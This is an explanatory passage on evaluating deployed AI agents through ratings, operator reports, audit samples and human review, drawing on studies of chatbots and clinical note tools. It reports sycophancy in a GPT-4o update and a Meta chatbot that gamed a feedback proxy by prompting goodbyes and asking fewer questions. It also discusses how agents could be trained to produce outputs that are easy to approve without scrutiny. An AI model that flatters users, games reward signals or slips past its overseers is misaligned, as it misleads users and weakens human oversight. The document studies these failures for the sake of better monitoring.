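OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how this happened. The company had added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to its training signals. The new model generally did well on standard tests, and the small number of users who tried it seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt its behaviour was slightly off, but none of the tests required for release measured sycophancy. OpenAI released the update despite the testers' concerns because users had responded well. By Sunday, April 27, this was clearly a mistake. The company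 changed the model's instructions that night and began restoring the previous version the next day.

OpenAI's early assessment was that several changes had together weakened the main training signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. It thought the ratings had probably contributed, but also named changes to the model's memory and the use of newer data. *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025) puts more of the blame on ratings, reporting that OpenAI's teams found training had given too much weight to conversations that users liked.

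The user trial's measurements may well have been accurate. People in the trial preferred the new version's answers, and Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that these users were also more likely to come back each day. But OpenAI had trained the model partly to earn users' approval, so their approval was weak evidence that the training had gone well. The standard tests didn't depend on ratings, but they didn't cover flattery, so the testers' unease was the only warning.

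OpenAI promised to let such concerns block a release, even when user trials look good, and to add tests for sycophancy. Its first statement about the update, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, also said the company had focused too much on short-term feedback and would give more weight to long-term satisfaction. That may help, depending on how satisfaction is measured. OpenAI's *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for* (2025) says the company still tracks whether users return, as a sign that they find ChatGPT useful. In the April trial, the flattering version had also scored better on that measure.

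### Reading a rating and optimising for it

A principal can learn how users feel about a service from their ratings, but the ratings can become misleading once the principal changes the agent to raise them.

Users gave a "Love" reaction to only about 0.1% of messages from Meta's chatbot. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* reports that a model's predictions of these reactions had a correlation of 0.95 with changes in the real rate across ten versions of the chatbot, none of which had been trained directly to attract the reaction. However, the model was poor at telling factual answers from false ones, so its predictions were mainly about tone.

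When Meta trained the chatbot to score well on the predictions, the most heavily trained version received 28% more Love reactions, but its helpfulness score fell by 16%. Users often gave the reaction when saying goodbye, and the share of messages containing "bye" rose from 0.7% to 2.8%. The chatbot also asked about half as many follow-up questions. An insurer's agent that did the same might not ask when the damage happened.

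A second measure can show when optimisation has gone too far. *CharacterFlywheel* describes a chatbot whose developers used two automated scorers, one trained on users' conversations and one on the company's internal conversations. For version 12, the first scorer rated the new replies above the previous version's in 70.7% of comparisons, a larger share than for other versions, but the second in only 43.7%. In the live test, users' depth of engagement fell by 2.9%. The developers now treat a large difference between the scorers, or a result above 65%, as a warning.

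Even without training anything, the insurer optimises for ratings whenever it keeps the version of the agent with the best ratings, rewrites the instructions to raise them or pays the vendor a bonus for them. Part of the resulting error comes from luck. If the manager tried ten equally good versions and got about 600 answers for each, the best-rated one would on average seem 2.5 percentage points better than it was. Collecting new ratings for that version would remove this error, but if it had scored well by granting undeserved refunds, the new ratings would be just as high.

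The manager should choose between versions mainly by whether they handled requests correctly, and use ratings to find out what users dislike. A separate system should send the questionnaire, so the agent can't ask for five stars or choose when the question appears. If ratings rise after an update but checks of refunds and advice show no improvement, the manager should read some of the top-rated conversations before keeping the new version.

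## Collecting reports from operators

A policyholder who answers a questionnaire can describe one or two conversations with the agent. The claims staff deal with the agent's work every day, so they may notice that it asks for the wrong form whenever a tenant reports a leak. Likewise, a clinician who reads the hospital tool's draft notes every day learns what it tends to get wrong.

Operators learn about the agent in several ways:

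- They correct its errors. When a clinician changes a wrong dose before signing the note, the patient never learns of the mistake, and management finds only the corrected version in the record.
- They take over from it. A member of the claims staff who receives a conversation halfway through can see what the agent told the policyholder and where it got stuck.
- They work around its weaknesses. Shah, Hines and colleagues (2026), in *End-to-End Evaluation and Governance of an EHR-Embedded AI Agent for Clinicians*, describe a note-writing tool called Hyperscribe that would not stop a recording while it was paused. A clinician had to resume the recording first and then stop it. The company's tests could not have found this because they scored only the notes.

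Workarounds can also make the agent look better than it is. If claims staff tell tenants to phone instead, the agent's failure rate falls because it receives fewer of the requests it handles badly.

### Handovers to staff

Handovers are the easiest part of this evidence to collect, because the software can log each one even if nobody writes a report. The number alone is hard to interpret, because the agent may have failed or may have correctly passed on a claim that only staff can approve. A low number can also be a bad sign if the agent isn't handing over customers it can't help.

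The number of handovers can change for reasons unrelated to the agent's quality. PYMNTS's *California Puts a 15-Minute Clock on AI Customer Service Handoffs* (2026) describes a state law that, from January 1, 2027, will require businesses with revenue above $500 million to put a customer through to a member of staff, or arrange to phone them, within 15 minutes. Each breach can cost up to $5,000. Handovers at those businesses may rise that January even if their agents are no worse. Pricing can instead encourage fewer handovers. Zendesk, which sells customer service software, no longer charges for conversations that a human finishes, so it earns more when its agent finishes them alone.

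The insurer's manager can learn more by requiring staff to record, before they close a conversation they took over, whether the agent had already told the policyholder something wrong. Suppose the agent hands over 1,500 of its 10,000 conversations a month, and staff answer yes in 120 cases. If their answers are right, the agent had misinformed the policyholder in 8% of the handovers. Staff answered for every handover, so the 8% covers all of them, but it doesn't cover the 8,500 conversations that the agent finished alone. If 5% of all conversations (500) failed and these 120 were the only failures among the handovers, the other 380 failures would be in conversations that staff never saw.

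### The hospital study

Most reports from operators are voluntary, and few operators write them. *Patient Safety Risks from AI Scribes* (Dai, Huang and colleagues, 2025) examines comments on Abridge, a tool that drafts notes from consultations, in a large US hospital system. Clinicians chose whether to use the tool and could comment on individual notes within the app. Between June 2024 and October 2025, 470 physicians used it in 50,123 encounters and wrote comments on 467 of them (0.93%). Only 55 physicians wrote any comments, and one wrote 151.

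The researchers used software to group the comments by topic. They set aside 77 that did not concern safety, some of which praised the tool for spelling "restless legs syndrome" correctly. The other 390 fell into eight groups:

| Subject | Comments | Share | Typical problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medication | 72 | 18.5% | Misspelled drug names, wrong doses, vague instructions for changing a dose |
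| Sleep medicine | 67 | 17.2% | Missing symptoms, missing phone number for the sleep centre |
| Wording and references to patients | 61 | 15.6% | Misspelled names, wrong pronouns |
| Discussions during the visit | 59 | 15.1% | Risks and benefits of surgery left out |
| Who said what | 37 | 9.5% | A caregiver's history confused with the patient's |
| Layout | 34 | 8.7% | Examination findings placed in the patient's history |
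| Assessment and plan | 32 | 8.2% | Missing or disorganised information |
| History and plan | 28 | 7.2% | Missing diagnoses, problems that nobody had discussed |

Medication errors came first, and they are among the most dangerous because another doctor may rely on the dose in the note. The hospital can act without knowing how common these errors are, for example by telling clinicians to check every dose before they sign the note.

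The list also depends heavily on a few people. The sleep medicine group seems to reflect one specialist who commented often. When the researchers kept at most ten comments from each physician, only 101 of the 390 remained. The limit affected just five physicians, so those five had written about 340 of the comments, or 87%. A group of 13 comments about sleep medicine remained after the limit, so at least three came from someone other than the specialist. The problem is therefore more likely to be real, but this doesn't show that the tool was worse at sleep medicine than at anything else.

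### Why the comments cannot give a rate

The 390 comments amount to 0.8% of the encounters. Physicians reported more than three quarters of the errors that affected safety if 1% of the notes contained one, but about 4% if 20% did. The comments alone can't show which error rate is closer to the truth. As Dai and colleagues point out, a physician who writes nothing may have had nothing to report, or may have corrected the note without reporting the error.

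Comparisons over time or between departments have the same weakness. If reports double from February to March, errors may have doubled, or a manager may have reminded staff to report them. The shares in the table also reflect only what physicians chose to mention. A physician can see an invented diagnosis on the page but has to remember what the patient said to notice an omission, so omissions may be more common than the comments suggest.

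A survey of clinicians reached more people but produced less detail. Dai and colleagues analysed 428 responses from 279 physicians, most of whom used other companies' tools. Some said the notes needed only minor editing, while others said they needed extensive editing. Physicians also described wrong immunisation records and invented examination findings. Investigators can't trace these general impressions to a particular note, as they can with a comment in the app, but the survey includes people who would never comment on single notes.

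### What happened to 107 reports at Hyperscribe

A report is more useful if someone investigates it. Canvas Medical, which makes Hyperscribe, collected 107 comments from clinicians between September and December 2025 and linked each to a record of the investigation. In 42, the tool had failed to produce the right entries for the patient's chart, often because the treatment plan was too short. Twenty-two comments concerned the controls, 18 the level of detail, and 8 confusion about who was speaking. Twenty-six included positive remarks. Some comments fell into more than one category.

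One clinician wrote that a note was nearly perfect except that it recorded the psychiatric problems of the patient's father as the patient's own. Hyperscribe logs each step from recording to chart entry, so the engineers could trace the error to vague instructions about identifying speakers. They rewrote the instructions and switched to a speech recognition service that was better at telling voices apart. Only two later comments mentioned the problem.

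Shah and colleagues sort the results of investigations into six categories, but their published tally gives a result for only 19:

| Result | Number |
|---|---|
| The company explained that the tool was working as designed | 7 |
| The company fixed something | 6 |
| The customer needed its own settings | 4 |
| The company recorded a request for a new feature | 2 |
| The company asked the clinician for more information | None listed |
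| The company opened a longer technical investigation | None listed |

At least 62 comments with no positive remarks have no published result. The example given of a longer technical investigation is one patient's data contaminating another's for an unclear reason, which is more serious than anything in the tally. The largest category also needs careful interpretation, because the company that built the tool decided which complaints were misunderstandings. If several clinicians expect the tool to fill in a field that it leaves blank, patients' records may have gaps whether or not the design is at fault.

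The share of comments that reported errors fell from 79% in September to 30% in December, and the share of positive comments rose from 14% to 45%. Shah and colleagues see this as evidence that acting on feedback worked. The percentages are consistent with as few as 14 comments in September and 20 in December, but even with so few, chance alone would rarely produce such a large drop. A more serious problem is that these are shares of comments, not of notes, so the trend would have looked the same if clinicians had given up on reporting errors. The researchers also acknowledge that keen users may be over-represented.

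The reports clearly helped the company fix particular faults, but newer language models probably did more for the general quality of the notes. In the company's own tests on 823 cases, changes to the tool's instructions and data formats left its median score at about 84%. The score rose to about 95% when the company switched to newer models.

### Pooling reports

A single report may describe a one-off mistake, but twenty similar ones suggest a fault in the agent. *Aggregated Individual Reporting for Post-Deployment Evaluation* (Dai, Raji and colleagues, 2026) sets out a way to find such patterns. People affected by a particular AI system report specific experiences, an administrator pools the reports over time, and certain results lead to action.

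The administrator can accept reports only from people who use the system, or also from their families and others its output affects, such as patients. Administrators differ in what they know and what they can do about a problem. A developer has the most information and can fix the system, but it can also ignore what it finds. A hospital can't change a vendor's tool, but it can restrict its use and press the vendor for a fix. An outside organisation can use publicity or the courts, but it sees little beyond the reports and may run out of money.

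The second column below follows their hospital example, and the third applies the design to the insurer:

| Decision | Hospital's note-writing tool | Insurer's agent |
|---|---|---|
| Who may report | Healthcare workers who use the tool | Claims staff and the complaints team |
| What a report contains | Free text, the draft note and the edits | The conversation, the type of error and a short description |
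| How to pool the reports | Group them by topic | Count each type every week, along with the number of people who reported it |
| What triggers action | A pattern that matters clinically, such as errors with medicines taken on a schedule | Twice the usual number from at least three people, or a single report of serious harm |
| What happens then | The hospital tells the vendor and gives clinicians guidance | The manager searches for similar conversations and takes the topic away from the agent if necessary |

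The manager has to set the trigger high enough to avoid frequent false alarms. Suppose staff usually file about 10 reports a week for each of eight types of error. If reports arrive independently, a given type will reach 20 by chance in about one week in 290. With eight types, there will be a false alarm about every 36 weeks, which is tolerable. A trigger of 15 would produce at least one in about half of all weeks. This calculation ignores the possibility that one enthusiastic person, like the sleep specialist, files many of the reports, but the requirement for three different people guards against that.

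Sequential tests limit the total risk of a false alarm, however often someone checks the data. Dai and colleagues describe one for detecting whether an algorithm harms a particular group, such as some of a bank's loan applicants. Their test still needs assumptions about how much reporting rates differ between groups.

Comparing two American systems shows the benefit of pooling reports. The Vaccine Adverse Event Reporting System collects reports of possible side effects, and officials look for effects that appear unusually often with a particular vaccine. During the COVID-19 vaccinations, doctors first noticed individual cases of myocarditis, an inflammation of the heart. Later analysis of the pooled reports helped show that the raised risk was confined to younger men. By contrast, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau forwards each complaint about a bank to that bank, which must respond.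 Academics have found troubling patterns in these complaints, but Dai and colleagues know of no enforcement or legislation that resulted from them.

The pooling method can lose reports too. In the hospital study, the software's first attempt left 148 comments ungrouped, although they clearly included safety problems. A manager who read only the group summaries would have missed almost a third of the comments.

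### How silent correction hides failure

If operators correct errors well, the service can look good even when the agent does not. Azevedo (2026), in *Minimal Oversight*, separates the agent's success before anyone corrects its work from the success rate after correction, and uses the term "masking" for cases where the second hides a weakness in the first. If *u* is the uncorrected success rate and operators fix a share *c* of the errors, then

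success after correction = *u* + (1 − *u*) × *c*.

Suppose the hospital's tool drafts 10,000 notes and gets 80% of them right. Clinicians fix 1,500 of the 2,000 drafts that contain errors, and the other 500 go into patients' records. Someone who examined only the signed notes would conclude that the tool is right 95% of the time. If the hospital then let the tool file notes without review, the number of wrong notes would rise from 500 to 2,000.

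Very different tools can produce the same 95%:

| Right before correction | Errors that clinicians fix | Right after correction | Notes corrected per 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 87.5% | 95% | 3,500 |
| 80% | 75% | 95% | 1,500 |
| 90% | 50% | 95% | 500 |

In the first row, the clinicians are doing much of the tool's work. In the last row, the tool is better but the clinicians have become less careful, so patients gain nothing. Management needs both figures. Success after correction measures what patients receive, but Azevedo argues that only the uncorrected figure should determine how much the agent may do alone.

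The same arithmetic shows how much checking a target requires. If clinicians fix 75% of the errors in the notes they check and the hospital wants 95% of notes to be right, they must check every note from a tool that is right 80% of the time. If the tool is right 90% of the time, they need to check only two thirds of its notes. If it is right 60% of the time, checking every note would raise the share that are right only to 90%. This assumes that clinicians never introduce errors and fix the same share however many there are, though tired clinicians probably fix a smaller share.

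If the hospital stores each draft with the signed note, it can count corrections without asking anyone to report them. It should count changes to doses or diagnoses separately from changes of style, because otherwise edits by a physician who dislikes the tool's prose will make the tool look dangerous. The 500 errors that clinicians missed do not appear in the edits, so the hospital has to audit notes against recordings to find them.

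The insurer can do the same for handovers by recording what staff changed after they took over. If an employee replaces the agent's list of required documents without reporting it, the system should keep both lists. Staff are more likely to cooperate if management doesn't judge them by how many corrections they make, since that could make a careful worker look slow.

### Checking the operator's checking

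Sometimes another company stands between the principal and the agent. Suppose the insurer pays a contractor to run its chat service, and the contractor uses a vendor's agent. The insurer may have no contract with the vendor and no access to the agent's logs.

*Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026) proposes a way to monitor such chains. The contractor monitors the agent, writes a summary of its performance and signs it cryptographically. The insurer checks how well the contractor monitors the agent, and relies on a third party to certify the contractor's methods. The signature shows who wrote the report and that nobody has altered it since, but the report can still be wrong, for example if the contractor applies a certified method carelessly.

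The insurer can test the contractor's work by repeating some of it. Suppose the contractor checked 200 random conversations and reported 10 failures, or 5%. The insurer rechecks 50 of the 190 that passed, chosen at random, and finds that 4 should have failed. That suggests the contractor missed about 15 failures among the 190, so the true failure rate is around 12.5% (25 out of 200). With only 50 rechecks, the rate could be from about 7% to 23%, but even 7% is above the 5% the contractor reported. The insurer should also choose the original 200 from a complete list of conversations, because a contractor that picks them can leave out the worst.

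The insurer can test voluntary reports in a similar way, using errors it already knows about. If upheld complaints revealed 20 errors in conversations that passed through the contractor's staff, and the staff had reported 6 of them, they seem to report about 30% of errors. A month with 30 reports would then mean about 100 errors, although with so few known cases the figure could be from 55 to 250. Complaints also tend to involve conspicuous errors, so staff probably report a smaller share of less obvious ones.

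Some reports are lost at every step. If staff tell the contractor about 30% of the errors and the contractor passes on half of those, the vendor hears about 15% of all errors. The vendor may conclude that its agent rarely fails, especially if the contractor reports only the cases it can't fix itself.

### The European rules

The European Union's AI Act legally requires this flow of information for high-risk systems. *Article 72*, as published by the AI Act Service Desk, requires the developer, which the Act calls the provider, to actively and systematically collect and analyse data on the system's performance throughout its lifetime. The data may come from deployers, the organisations that use the system, or from other sources. The provider must also have a written monitoring plan. A 2026 amendment requires the European Commission to publish guidance and a template for these plans by September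 2, 2027.

The AI Act Service Desk's *Article 26* covers the deployer. Paragraph 5 requires it to monitor the system according to the provider's instructions and, where relevant, to inform the provider. More serious problems call for more:

- If the deployer has reason to think that the system presents a risk even when used as instructed, it must stop using it and tell the provider or distributor and the market surveillance authority without undue delay.
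- If it identifies a serious incident, it must immediately tell the provider first, then the importer or distributor and the authorities.

Deployers must also keep the automatic system logs under their control for at least six months. These logs give an investigator evidence besides the deployer's own account. Financial institutions can meet the monitoring duty by following the internal governance rules in financial services law.

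Most of this does not apply yet. According to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*, the amendments took effect on July 27, 2026, just before many of the original rules would have started to apply. The amending regulation, available on the EU's legal database EUR-Lex, postpones the section that contains Article 26, so deployers' duties now begin on December 2, 2027 for high-risk uses listed in the Act's Annex III, and on August 2, 2028 for AI in products covered by the safety laws listed in Annex I.

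Article 72 is in a different chapter, which the postponement does not name, so it appears to apply from the general starting date of August 2, 2026. It can have little practical effect before the later dates, because the postponed sections contain both the rules for classifying a system as high-risk and the requirements that the provider must monitor the system against. An agent that answers questions about insurance policies may never count as high-risk, but the insurer could still write the same duties into its contract with the vendor.

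In *Post-Deployment Accountability in AI Governance*, Mumtaz, Noor and Mumtaz (2026) found no evidence of the monitoring that Article 72 requires in 77.1% of 480 incidents from 2020 to 2026 in a public database. This figure may overstate how many companies fail to monitor their systems, because the researchers relied mainly on keyword searches of incident reports. These reports are often news stories, and a journalist may not mention a company's monitoring even if it exists. The researchers also say their coding is no substitute for a legal judgment, and nearly all the incidents happened before Article 72 could have applied.

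They also found that 87.5% of the incidents detected by a company's own monitoring complied at least partly with the EU rules, compared with 5.3% of those that outsiders detected. This comparison is partly circular, because they judged whether a company had monitored its system partly by how the incident came to light. Companies detected only 24 of the 480 incidents themselves, but the true share is probably higher, since a company that catches and fixes an error early has little reason to publicise it.

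## Inspecting a sample of the service directly

An *audit sample* can reveal failures that complaints, ratings and staff reports miss because nobody noticed them or chose to mention them. The insurer's manager draws conversations at random, and an inspector checks each one against the policy and the records. Every conversation is equally likely to be drawn, so the share of the sample that failed is an estimate of the base failure rate.

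### Drawing and reading the cases

The manager should draw the sample from a complete list of the month's conversations, including those that broke off early or went to staff. Reading the first 400 would be easier but can mislead if the list is not in random order. In *How User-AI Mistreatment Occurs and Matters in Conversational Systems?* (2026), a study of people who mistreat chatbots, a person checked a model judge's verdicts on the first rows of a list that was not in random order. Five of the study's seven confirmed cases were in the first 22 rows, so the agreement between person and judge on the rows checked was poor evidence about the rest.

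The inspector also needs more than the conversation. Khoury, Lin and Mishra (2026), in *SAGE*, give the example of a user who asks to book in Oxford. The agent fluently confirms Cambridge and never records the number of people. A careful reader might catch the wrong city, but only the booking record shows that the number is missing. The insurer's inspector should therefore get a file with the same evidence the model judge gets, including what happened to the claim afterwards. Sampling conversations from about two months ago helps, because by then the file can show whether a promised refund arrived. The file should leave out the model judge's score and the policyholder's rating, which could sway the inspector.

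If some records are missing, the inspector shouldn't swap those cases for easier ones. Suppose 80 of 400 conversations failed and another 20 can't be judged. The failure rate in the sample is then between 20% and 25%.

The manager should write down what counts as a failure before anyone reads a case. Otherwise, inspectors will each decide for themselves whether, for example, an agent has failed if it gives the wrong deadline for a claim and corrects it three messages later.

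A second inspector should read perhaps 100 of the 400 conversations without seeing the first inspector's verdicts. The results might look like this:

| | Second inspector: failed | Second inspector: passed |
|---|---|---|
| First inspector: failed | 12 | 4 |
| First inspector: passed | 3 | 81 |

They agree on 93 conversations, but two people assigning failures at random at these rates would agree on about 74. *Cohen's kappa* corrects for this by dividing the agreement beyond chance by the maximum possible agreement beyond chance, which gives (0.93 − 0.74) / (1 − 0.74), or about 0.73. A kappa of 1 would mean perfect agreement. In *IB-RL* (2026), two trained annotators read 200 conversations and judged whether a simulated customer had really agreed to add a business contact. They agreed on 88%, with a kappa of 0.76, so they disagreed on 24 conversations even with a yes-or-no question about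 a single event.

The overlap also gives a rough estimate of how many failures both inspectors missed. The second inspector caught 12 of the 16 failures the first inspector found, or 75%. If the second inspector caught 75% of all failures, the 15 they found would imply a total of 20, one more than the 19 the two found together. The real number is probably higher, because two people tend to miss the same subtle faults. Two annotators checked 200 turns for Khoury and colleagues and agreed closely, with a kappa of 0.94, yet people had trouble noticing when the agent ignored something the user had told it.

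A third person can settle the seven disputed cases, but the manager should keep the original verdicts and the reason for each disagreement. If several disputes involve the same question, the standard needs a rule for it, and the inspectors have to recheck the cases they have already marked.

### How many conversations to read

Suppose the inspector finds 80 failures in 400 conversations, or 20%. The margin of error is

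1.96 × √(0.2 × 0.8 / 400) ≈ 0.04,

or about 4 percentage points. The manager can therefore expect that between 1,600 and 2,400 of the month's 10,000 conversations failed. The size of the pool hardly matters, and 400 conversations out of 100,000 would give almost the same margin. Halving the margin takes four times as much reading.

| Conversations read | Time at five minutes each | Margin if 20% fail | Margin if 5% fail | Chance of seeing a failure that occurs once in 1,000 |
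|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 8 hours | 8 points | 4 points | 10% |
| 400 | 33 hours | 4 points | 2 points | 33% |
| 1,600 | 133 hours | 2 points | 1 point | 80% |
| 3,000 | 250 hours | 1 point | Under 1 point | 95% |

The last column is 1 − 0.999^*n*, where *n* is the number of conversations read. A sample of 400 is enough to measure a common failure but will usually miss a rare one. If the inspector finds no case of some failure in *n* conversations, its true rate could still be as high as about 3/*n*. For 400 conversations that is 0.75%, or 75 cases a month. That rate may be tolerable for clumsy greetings but not for wrongly telling people they are insured.

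The manager can find rare failures with less reading if they know where to look. Suppose a failure occurs once in 1,000 conversations overall, but only when policyholders ask about floods, and 5% of conversations are about floods. The failure then occurs in one of every 50 flood conversations, so reading about 150 of them at random gives a 95% chance of seeing it. The manager can also read extra conversations from small groups of customers. If tenants account for a tenth of the insurer's conversations, a sample of 400 contains only about 40 of theirs, and the margin of error for tenants alone is around 12 points. Conversations from a group sampled more heavily need less weight in the overall rate, or that group will distort it.

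The margin of error accounts only for chance in which cases are sampled. An inspector who overlooks half of the failures would report a credible-looking rate of 10%, with a margin of 3 points, when the true rate is 20%.

### An audit of three note-writing products

In the hospital feedback study, physicians commented on fewer than 1% of the notes an AI tool had drafted. In *One note in three*, Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026) instead examined every note in a set. They ran 142 consultations through three commercial products in June and August 2026. Of the consultations, 57 were recorded British ones between real clinicians and actors, 45 were simulated American ones, and the researchers wrote the other 40. One product wrote two versions of each note, so there were 565 notes in all.

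Language models did most of the inspecting, in three stages:

1. Claude Opus 5 went through every note 12 times. Eleven passes each looked for one known type of error, and the twelfth looked for anything else. This produced 13,678 candidate errors, of which the model rated 5,898 important enough to keep.
2. Two models from different developers, Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.5, read the full note and transcript for each candidate. Their instruction was to reject it "if at all defensible".
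3. If both models upheld a candidate, it counted as an error. If they disagreed, GPT-5.4 decided.

Only 618 candidates survived, representing roughly 265 distinct errors, since different passes often found the same one. Of the 565 notes, 177 had at least one surviving candidate (31.3%, 95% confidence interval 27.0% to 35.6%).

Some of the errors were dangerous. One product replaced the ibuprofen that a patient took for cramps with nifedipine, a blood pressure drug that nobody had mentioned. Another recorded an aspirin allergy in a patient with chest pain, although the patient's answer about allergies was inaudible. Two products described physical examinations that could not have happened, because the consultations were by telephone. Other errors might be rarer in a real hospital, where the tool could take the patient's name and sex from the record. Excluding invented identities and dates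 lowers the rate to 24.8%.

Two clinicians then checked small samples without knowing which candidates the models had upheld. The first, a physician and one of the paper's authors, confirmed 20 of 21 upheld errors. The second, who had no other part in the study, confirmed 12 of 12. But the samples also contained 13 candidates that the models had rated important and then rejected, and the clinicians judged all 13 to be genuine errors. In a separate check of ten rejected omissions, the physician author judged eight and agreed with the models' decision to reject all eight.

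In the main checks, the clinicians confirmed 45 of 46 candidate errors. Either nearly all the candidates were real errors, or people tend to confirm an error when asked to, and Fox and colleagues acknowledge that they can't tell which. An insurer could avoid this problem by including some conversations known to be sound and falsely flagging them as containing errors.

The 31.3% also depends on the mix of consultations the researchers chose, so it isn't the base failure rate of any hospital. The rate ran from 13.5% of notes in one group of scripted consultations to 43.4% in the British recordings. The overall figure leaves out errors that no pass flagged and any real errors among the 7,780 candidates that the first model filtered out as unimportant. The audit had no clinician-written notes for comparison, so it can't show whether the products do worse than doctors. The researchers sell evaluation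 tools, but they used none of their own products in the audit and have published their instructions and all 618 findings.

### How the review instruction changes the result

Fox and colleagues also tested how much their result depended on the instruction to the reviewing models. They took about a fifth of the notes, with 1,295 candidate errors, and had Claude Opus 5 review them again. They used the same model and evidence, but now instructed the model to uphold anything a reasonable reviewer would want corrected before the note entered the record, even if it was minor or arguable.

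| Reviewer and instruction | Candidates confirmed | Notes with a confirmed error |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5, strict | 9.3% | 27.8% |
| GPT-5.5, strict | 17.8% | 54.8% |
| Both models and the tiebreak, strict | 10.3% | 27.8% |
| Claude Opus 5, lenient towards the candidate errors | 79.0% | 96.5% |

The new instruction raised the share of candidates confirmed from 9.3% to 79.0%. It moved 902 candidates from rejected to confirmed and none the other way. Adding a second model and a tiebreak to the strict review changed the share by only one percentage point. The choice of model mattered more than these additions, since GPT-5.5 alone found errors in about twice as many notes as Claude Opus 5 under the same strict instruction.

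Neither instruction gives the true rate, because they define an error differently. The results differed most for text under the wrong heading, where the strict panel confirmed 4.3% of candidates and the lenient reviewer confirmed 88.5%, presumably because such text is untidy but seldom false. Whether a dose is wrong is less debatable, and the strict panel confirmed a larger share of wrong doses and measurements than of any other type of error.

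A standard also has to specify where information must appear. The researchers looked at 40 omissions that the panel had rejected and found that it rejected 10 of them because the missing fact was elsewhere in the note. A doctor who reads only the medication list might well call that an omission.

Human reviewers have the same trouble as models. Fox and colleagues cite a study in which ten clinicians judged whether errors flagged in notes were real, and they agreed with each other only slightly more than expected by chance (0.24 on a kappa-like scale). Adding reviewers won't fix this if each has a different idea of what counts as an error.

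For the insurer, a failure rate of 20% therefore means little unless the manager knows what standard the inspectors used. The manager could ask them to record whether anything in each conversation needed correcting, and whether the policyholder could have lost money or cover as a result. The first figure might be 20% and the second 4%, and a vendor could truthfully quote only the second. If the manager tightens the standard in June, inspectors should also mark some of May's conversations under the new one, or the agent will seem to have got worse when only the standard changed.

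### What people miss when they check an agent's work

Even with a clear standard, an inspector can examine faulty work and miss the fault. *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) measured how often this happens. Its 36 participants, who all knew at least basic Python, each completed six short programming tasks with an AI agent. In two tasks the agent's code was correct, in two it had a fault that an automatic check caught, and in two it had a silent fault that the check missed. The researchers told participants that the check covered only basic functions. Participants could read the code, run it with their own examples and question the agent.

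One task was to add up a member's charges, but the agent's code ignored refunds instead of subtracting them. Rerunning the supplied example might not have exposed this error. A participant who entered a charge and an equal refund would have seen a nonzero balance instead of zero.

Data were available for 71 of the tasks with silent faults, and participants fixed the fault in 28 of them (39%). Most of the failures were not due to idleness, since participants had done something beyond the compulsory check in 65 cases:

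- In 23 cases they checked only in a general way, for example by asking the agent to look over its own code.
- In 5 they tested for a plausible problem, but not the one that was there.
- In 35 they produced evidence of the fault. They misread it in 5 of these, and in another 4 they recognised the fault but did not manage to fix it.
- In the last 2 they fixed the fault by other means.

In 34 of the 43 cases where participants missed the fault, they rated their confidence in the finished code at 4 or 5 out of 5. Confidence was about as high when they had fixed the fault, so the insurer's manager can't use an inspector's confidence to decide which verdicts to trust. Time was a better guide, as participants averaged 10.8 minutes when they dealt with the fault and 5.8 when they didn't, though some of the extra time must have gone into the repair.

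Seeing a visible failure may have made participants more careful, but only briefly. They fixed 12 of 24 silent faults that came immediately after a visible one, but only 1 of 11 when a single correct task came in between. Only six people were in that second group, so the drop could be much smaller than it looks. After participants saw how their first three solutions had done, the share of silent faults they fixed rose from 28% to 51%. They checked no more often, but their checks were better targeted. Practice may explain some of the improvement, and the tasks varied in difficulty, with success rates from 8% to 75%.

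These were short exercises with planted faults. Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026), in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, interviewed 17 developers in July and August 2025 about how they oversaw agents in their own jobs. Most of the developers put effort into instructing the agent and planning the task with it. They rarely watched it work, partly because they gave it small tasks that it finished quickly, and relied on reviewing the result. For that review they described four shortcuts:

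- They read the agent's plan and assumed that it had followed it.
- They took passing tests as proof that the code was right.
- They skimmed the code or the agent's summary for anything odd.
- They trusted the agent on subjects they didn't know. One developer released a feature in a programming language that he had not known a month earlier. He had read every line, and the lines "looked legit".

An inspector at the insurer might take equivalent shortcuts, accepting the agent's closing summary or passing a conversation because the claim went through. Not every developer in the study took shortcuts, and one said he approved every line of code for serious projects. The interviews can't show how many faults the shortcuts let through. Twelve of the 17 developers also worked for the same company as the researchers, and the agents they used are now more than a year old.

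An agent can reach an acceptable answer by a faulty method. *The Oversight Fallacy*, by Passi and Singh of the research institute Data & Society, reports on fieldwork in a computational biology laboratory where scientists were testing how well agents could do routine analyses. In one task, the agent had to compare how fast a group of fruit flies moved with a light on and with it off. It should have calculated an average for each fly and then averaged those, but it used a single fly to represent the group. That fly happened to move at about the average speed, so the answer fell within the permitted range and the agent passed. The scientists discovered the mistake only when they went through the agent's steps. With different flies, the same method could have given a wrong answer.

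The lead researcher also described a fault that is hard to see even in the steps. Some programming languages number the first frame of a video 0 and others number it 1. An agent that moves data between them without adjusting for this attaches every label to the wrong frame, but the code runs without errors and the graph still looks plausible.

Reading all the steps is often impractical. Passi and Singh cite a test in which five cooperating agents worked out which two birthplaces of American presidents are farthest apart from west to east. The agents exchanged 90 messages, and their log was 7,230 words long, which takes about half an hour to read. If the insurer's records were that long, inspecting 400 conversations would take 200 hours instead of 33.

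The laboratory's lead researcher checked one task more quickly by plotting the positions of a fly's left and right front legs. The two lines should alternate as the fly walks, and if they don't, something has gone wrong earlier in the analysis. An insurer could likewise put the few facts that decide a refund at the top of the file: the date of cancellation, the rule that applies, the amount due and the amount paid. The inspector would still need the full log for cases that look wrong and for a few that look right.

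### Whether people can keep up

Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, argue that this problem will get worse as agents improve. Agents produce plans, actions and explanations faster than anyone can read them, and repeatedly ask for permission to continue. People who approve one harmless request after another stop paying attention. They also get less practice at the work the agent now does, so they become worse at recognising mistakes. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described this in 1983 as an irony of automation, observing that the more a machine does, the less prepared its operator is to step in when it fails. Mitchell and colleagues add that developers may train agents on these careless approvals, which would reward plans and summaries that are easy to approve without scrutiny.

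Their proposals are meant to work in combination:

- Reviewers record their own view before they see the agent's recommendation.
- The agent finishes a logical unit of work and presents it for review as a whole, instead of asking about every step.
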